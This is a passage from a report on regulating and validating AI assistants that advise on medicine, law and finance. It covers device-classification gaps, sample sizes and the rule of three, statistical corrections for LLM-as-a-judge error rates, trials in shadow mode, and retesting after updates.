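Some of the assistants in this report don't have to meet any of these evidence requirements. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that a tool is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check. The same applies to a voice tool that drafts discharge summaries from a patient's record, provided it doesn't add recommendations. Either kind of tool could still leave warfarin out of a summary.

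Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends and claims as well as what it does. The same summariser can fall outside the definition until its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. Unintended outputs such as hallucinations don't by themselves give a product a new purpose, although the MHRA expects makers to design against them. TORTUS says in *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* that its product rose from Class I, where manufacturers certify most products themselves, to Class IIa in June 2026. Two products that write similar notes can therefore face very different demands for evidence.

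Under NHS safety standards, both the supplier and the hospital must identify and manage clinical hazards in health software, whether or not it is legally a medical device. But this leaves much of the judgement to the hospital. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs asked for more evidence about the tool before the NHS rolled it out nationally. One London trust had been using it since August 2025.

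Wellbeing products are harder to classify. Nu, an AI coach in Numan's weight-loss app, offers advice on food, exercise and habits, and the company says it isn't a medical device. Numan used the Airlock to explore what would happen if Nu also explained blood tests and remembered a patient's history. Workshop participants saw general lifestyle advice as outside device rules but grew less sure as the advice became more personal. According to the MHRA, features that each carry little risk can together turn a wellbeing product into something closer to a medical device. A developer who tests each new feature separately might not notice this change.

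Finance and law are similar. UK and US rules on investment advice apply to firms in the business of giving it, so they may not cover a general chatbot that answers a question about a fund. In England and Wales, only certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, is reserved for authorised people. Ordinary legal advice is not reserved, so an unregulated company can offer an assistant that explains to tenants or landlords their legal position. US states restrict legal practice more tightly, but their rules were written for people, and how they apply to software is often unclear.

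Consumer law covers some of these products, usually after they have reached the public. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. A claim like this can create a duty to hold evidence where no licensing rule does, but a company that makes no such claim avoids that duty.

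Britain may close some of the medical gaps. In a public consultation, 73% of 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure that healthcare AI is safe and performs well, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations that include staged rollouts, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, as summarised in MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government has not yet said which it will adopt.

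The commissioners also discussed AI systems sold directly to the public, according to the National AI Commission's minutes. The gap matters most for these products. A hospital can demand evidence from a supplier even when the law doesn't require it, and a clinician may notice a missing medicine. A patient on warfarin who asks a general chatbot about ibuprofen has neither protection, and if the chatbot's maker claims no medical purpose, device law doesn't require anyone to have tested the answer.

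## Designing a validation that could support a claim of fitness

A hospital, bank or law firm that wants more evidence than the law requires should ask for expert review of answers to real questions, followed by a trial in the place where people will use the assistant. An automated judge can reduce the work, but first someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

### Deciding what to prove

A claim that an assistant is safe can be tested only if it specifies the users, the task, the level of supervision and the highest acceptable rate of harm. For example, a developer might claim that when adults at home ask an assistant about non-prescription painkillers, with no pharmacist checking its answers, fewer than one answer in 1,000 will be seriously harmful. Whether that limit is strict enough depends partly on how many questions the assistant answers. At 100,000 questions a month, the limit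 would still allow almost 100 seriously harmful answers.

The developer also has to define serious harm in advance, including harm from omissions. Otherwise the experts may disagree about whether a missing warning is an error. For this assistant, the definition would include recommending an ibuprofen dose to someone on warfarin without warning them.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same first step in finance. Before choosing any metric, a bank should decide what counts as correct, acceptable, incomplete or unsafe behaviour, and when the assistant should pass a question to a member of staff.

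### Choosing the questions

To estimate how often an assistant gives harmful answers, testers need a random sample of the questions people really ask. Pharmacy helpline logs would be a good source, with names and other identifying details removed. Testers should otherwise leave the wording unchanged, even when a message has misspellings, omits facts or says "blood thinner" instead of "warfarin". They should also keep questions that the assistant ought to decline or answer with a question of its own. Otherwise, they won't find out whether the assistant recognises its limits.

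A random sample includes few people from small, high-risk groups. If 1% of users take a blood thinner, 3,000 random questions will include only about 30 from these users. Even if all 30 answers are safe, the true rate of harmful answers in this group could be almost 10%. Testers therefore need an extra sample of perhaps 300 questions from people on blood thinners, and should report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. A legal assistant might need an extra sample of questions from Wales, where housing law differs from England's.

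### Having experts rate the answers

At least two qualified people should rate each answer independently. They shouldn't know which system wrote it or how the judge scored it, because a high score could influence them. They need whatever a professional would normally consult, such as the patient's medicine list or the current statute. Without it, they can miss the same errors as the judge.

The experts should grade each error by the harm it could cause, as the doctors did in the study by Asgari and colleagues, and testers should report the number of serious errors as well as any average rating. It also helps to mix in some answers written by pharmacists or lawyers for comparison. If the experts mark 2% of the assistant's answers and 2% of the professionals' answers as seriously harmful, the assistant did no worse than the professionals on that measure.

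### How many answers to review

An assistant may give harmful answers even if testers find none in a sample. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of finding none in n random answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so testers who review n random answers and find none harmful can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

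| Reviews with no harmful answer | True rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The painkiller assistant would therefore need about 3,000 reviewed answers, none of them seriously harmful, to support its claim. One seriously harmful answer in 300 raises the upper limit on the rate of such answers from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule of three assumes that the experts recognise every harmful answer. If they miss one in five, 300 clean reviews are consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to about 1.25%, rather than 1%. The rule also assumes that the answers are independent, but ten versions of the same question provide less information than ten different questions.

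### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 answers and flags 2% of them as harmful. To interpret that figure, testers need the judge's recall (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless ones it flags). They can measure both on answers that experts have rated. If recall is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, then

True rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

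= (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.40 − 0.005) = 3.8%

About 380 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, almost twice the 200 that the judge flags. The judge flags 152 of the harmful answers and misses 228, and it also flags 48 harmless ones. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which harmful answers the judge missed.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that a raw count can be too high or too low. With the judge in this example, the count is too high when the true rate is below about 0.8%, because false alarms then outnumber missed harmful answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on informal fixes,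 such as combining verdicts from several prompts.

The corrected rate can be very uncertain. If the 40% recall came from 8 of 20 harmful answers, its 95% interval is roughly 22% to 61%, and that uncertainty alone allows true rates from about 2.5% to 7%. The false-alarm rate matters too, because most answers are harmless. If the 0.5% false-alarm rate came from 2 of 400 harmless answers, its 95% interval is roughly 0.14% to 1.8%. With recall fixed at 40%, the true rate would be about 4.7% at the low end of that interval and 0.5% at the high end.

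Lee and colleagues' formula combines these uncertainties and gives an interval of about 0.7% to 6.1% for this example. The upper limit is below 7% because the formula adjusts small counts differently. The interval for the raw count would be much narrower, at 1.7% to 2.3%, but it doesn't include the corrected rate of 3.8%.

Harmful answers are the hardest to collect. If 3.8% of answers are harmful, experts have to read about 530 random answers to find 20 harmful ones. Reading only the answers the judge flagged would be quicker, but it wouldn't show which harmful ones the judge missed. Testers can instead add errors to answers deliberately, but a judge may catch those more easily than real omissions.

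### Combining judge scores with expert ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to correct a judge's count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements. To apply it to an assistant, experts rate a random sample of answers and the judge scores the same sample. The difference between them then corrects the judge's count on a much larger set:

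Estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 1,000, experts find 4.0% harmful and the judge flags 2.2%. The estimated rate of harmful answers is 2.0 + (4.0 − 2.2) = 3.8%. This is slightly below the experts' 4.0% because the judge flagged a higher share of the sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than usual.

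The basic form of prediction-powered inference requires the sample to come from the same mix of answers as the large set. Lee and colleagues' correction doesn't, so testers can use it with a sample that contains extra harmful answers, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on the sample and the large set. However, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the sample is random.

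The basic method can be less precise than the experts' ratings alone when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's scores by an amount set from the data. A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method.

The next table shows the expected 95% margin of error for the judge in this example, with 10,000 judge scores, 1,000 random expert reviews and a true rate of 3.8%.

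| Method | Centre of the estimate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | 2.0% | ±0.3 |
| Count corrected for recall and false alarms | 3.8% | ±2.0 |
| Expert reviews alone | 3.8% | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8% | ±1.1 |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 3.8% | ±1.0 |

The judge therefore adds little to 1,000 random expert reviews, and using those reviews only to correct the judge's count gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 0.5%, basic prediction-powered inference would also be less precise than the expert reviews alone, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points.

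Lee and colleagues found something similar with votes from Chatbot Arena. For all seven judges on their chart, including Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected count was less precise than using the same number of human votes directly. The correction did better on an easier benchmark, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

Having the judge score more answers doesn't remove this limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge can multiply the value of each expert rating by at most

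1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In this example ρ² is about 0.29, so the limit is 1.4. A thousand expert reviews can do the work of at most about 1,400, even if the judge reads a million answers and agrees with the experts on 97% of them.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the assistant answers correctly. In their experiments, with models from 2024 or earlier, yes-or-no verdicts gave more than a twofold gain only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. The gain can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. That is probably true of checking whether a cited statute exists, but it may not be true of noticing a missing drug warning.

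### Choosing a judge

A developer with several candidate judges can test whether each one agrees with experts as closely as the experts agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 models. Three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the models scored the same answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801.

A judge passed the first test if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 judges did. The second test put each judge in a group with the three annotators and compared its average kappa with theirs. Of the 36 judges, 23 were within one standard deviation of the annotators' average kappa, and four were more than one standard deviation above it. The other nine failed the second test.

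Newer models weren't always better judges. The chat version of GPT-5 failed the second test, while Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, had one of the highest kappas. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the four most consistent judges were more reliable than people or were ignoring subtleties that people legitimately disagree about.

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 and Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753, because the human benchmark differs slightly for each judge. All the judges saw reference answers, and the datasets included company filings but no medical or legal material. The results therefore don't show which judge to use for scoring advice without reference answers.

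A hospital could still borrow the method and compare judges with several of its own clinicians. It would have to measure recall separately.

These comparisons use up expert time, so it matters which answers the experts rate. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to choose them:

1. The judge and several other models score every answer.
2. A program calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores across the whole set.
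3. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the experts have time to rate.
4. It picks the subset whose correlation is closest to the one for the whole set, and the experts rate only those answers.

The method assumes that a subset typical in this way will also show a typical correlation between the judge and the experts. Unell and colleagues tested it with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings. On average, its estimates of the judges' reliability had 18.7% less error than estimates from random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same precision. In a medical example, 25 ratings were as informative as 50. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, the 25 fewer ratings save $1,041.67.

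These are averages over many repetitions, but a developer would normally choose a subset only once. In single trials, Metric Match beat random selection 53.8% of the time, and only about half the time with 50 ratings, the largest number tested.

Metric Match also estimates correlation, which Unell and colleagues warn against confusing with accuracy. At a harm rate of 3.8%, a subset of 25 answers would contain about one harmful answer, far too few to measure recall. The method is most useful early in development, when a team wants to discard weak judges using a small subset of answers.

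The developer should keep the same judge once it has chosen one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to popularise such judges, warned that scores for single answers are likely to shift if the judge model changes. If the supplier withdraws the model, testers need to measure the replacement's recall and false-alarm rate on the expert-rated answers.

### Testing in real conditions

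Payzun and colleagues argue that banks should not approve an assistant on benchmark results alone. A benchmark usually tests a model on fixed questions, but a bank deploys a whole system that includes documents, a search component, prompts, software tools and rules for involving staff. A fault in any of these can lead a good model to give bad advice. An assistant may also use the wrong source, or do something it isn't allowed to do, and still give an answer that looks correct.

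A validation should gather evidence on data, model design, performance, governance and IT. LLM judges can provide some of the evidence on performance if their versions are fixed, their prompts are documented and experts check them regularly. When judges strongly disagree about an answer, an expert should review it, and the scores should not simply be averaged. The final report should list the worst failures and support a decision to approve the assistant, approve it with conditions or reject it.

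This position paper doesn't measure how many failures such a review would catch. Its writers work for Prometeia, which has validated these systems for financial institutions and so may benefit if banks do more validation. But the paper's central argument doesn't depend on their experience. The Cardiff landlord got the wrong notice period because the system retrieved an outdated guide, and a test that supplied the model with the right guide would have missed the problem.

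A trial can begin in *shadow mode*, where the assistant answers real questions but users see only the usual reply from staff. Experts then compare the two replies. The next step is a *canary release*, in which a small share of users get the assistant's answers and the developer can quickly switch the assistant off. Payzun and colleagues recommend both steps, along with human review, for assistants that carry out high-impact tasks. The TORTUS tests support this caution, because one safeguard that helped in simulations had no clear effect in real use.

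Shadow mode can't show how people will act on the answers. A patient may skip a warning in the last line, and a client may take "consider" to mean "buy". Testers should therefore ask some users in the canary release what they understood and what they did.

For a drafting tool, the trial also has to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. If 3.8% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of these, about 0.8% of the finished documents still contain one. The hospital should measure the catch rate again after a few months, in case doctors have become less careful.

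### Evidence for different uses

The table suggests what evidence to expect for three uses. No regulator prescribes these amounts, and the right number of reviews depends on how much harm an error could do.

| | Development testing | Supervised drafting | Unsupervised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Comparing two prompts | A doctor checks each discharge summary | A patient asks about painkillers at home |
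| Questions or cases | Realistic questions, including past failures | Random real cases from the hospital or firm, plus high-risk cases | Random real questions, plus high-risk groups, follow-up conversations and questions to decline |
| Expert review | Spot checks, including high-scoring answers | Several hundred drafts, with errors graded by severity | Enough answers to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious harm, often thousands |
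| Use of a judge | Comparing versions | Selecting drafts for extra review, once testers know its recall | Monitoring, with regular expert checks of answers it passes |
| Trial in use | Not needed | Shadow mode, then a small group of professionals whose error-catching the hospital or firm measures | Shadow mode, then supervised use, with supervision reduced in stages |
| Claim it could support | One version scores higher on this test | The tool is safe when these professionals check every draft | The assistant is safe for these users and questions without review |

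A reference-free score alone fits only the first column. Evidence for supervised drafting doesn't support unsupervised advice from the same model, because unsupervised advice would include the errors that professionals catch when they review drafts.

### Cost

Having two experts each review 3,000 answers, at five minutes per answer, would take 500 hours and cost $250,000 at the $500 an hour assumed in the Metric Match example. Many pharmacists and lawyers would charge less, but a small developer may still be unable to afford the review.

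Rejecting a bad assistant takes far fewer reviews than approving a good one. If 3.8% of an assistant's answers are harmful, the first 100 reviews have a 98% chance of including at least one. Testing can stop there if the result already rules out the claim, so only assistants with a realistic chance of passing need the full set of reviews.

A developer who can't afford 3,000 reviews can make a narrower claim. An assistant that covers only paracetamol doses for healthy adults has fewer ways to cause harm, and a higher error rate is acceptable if a pharmacist checks the answers. Hospitals that plan to buy the same product could also share the cost of testing it, then run smaller local trials.

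### Expert disagreement

Experts often disagree about the same answer. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on business decisions, considers human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. A developer can't avoid this problem by using an automated judge instead, because someone still has to decide whose ratings to check the judge against.

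Testers can report how much disagreement between experts affects the result. Suppose two experts both call 25 of 1,000 answers seriously harmful, and only one of them says the same of another 26. The rate of serious harm is 2.5% if both experts have to agree and 5.1% if one is enough. If the acceptable limit is 1%, the assistant fails either way. If the limit is 4%, the result depends on those 26 answers, so a third expert should examine them, using a drug reference or statute where one can settle the question.

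Competent professionals will still disagree on some questions. If they can't agree on whether a client should pay off a loan before investing, the assistant probably shouldn't give a confident answer either. Testers can add such questions to the list of those the assistant must refer to a person.

### Frequent updates

Repeating a full validation after every change to an assistant would be impractical. The experts who rated the first version may also no longer be available, a problem *EuroExec* describes for its own tests. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to keep using the judge's old recall and false-alarm rate.

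In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's lead, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
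| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting the scores with the same error rates for every model made the comparison worse. Prediction-powered inference picked the right model but greatly exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model, reporting their uncertainty and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor. The test used exam questions with known answers, so the effect on advice might be smaller or larger. But a new version of an assistant could easily make subtler errors than the old one, and the judge's recall would then fall without anyone noticing.

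The amount of retesting can depend on the change. After a small edit to a prompt or document, the developer can rerun the old questions, including every past failure, and have experts read the answers whose meaning has changed. A new language model rewords almost every answer, so experts need to review a new random sample and the developer needs to measure the judge's recall again. Payzun and colleagues similarly want banks to treat a new model, search component or prompt as a controlled change that triggers tests of known failures and high-risk cases.

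A hospital can keep the old version in service until the new one passes, but only if the company that supplies the underlying model keeps the old version available. The hospital should therefore agree with its supplier on a notice period long enough to repeat the tests.
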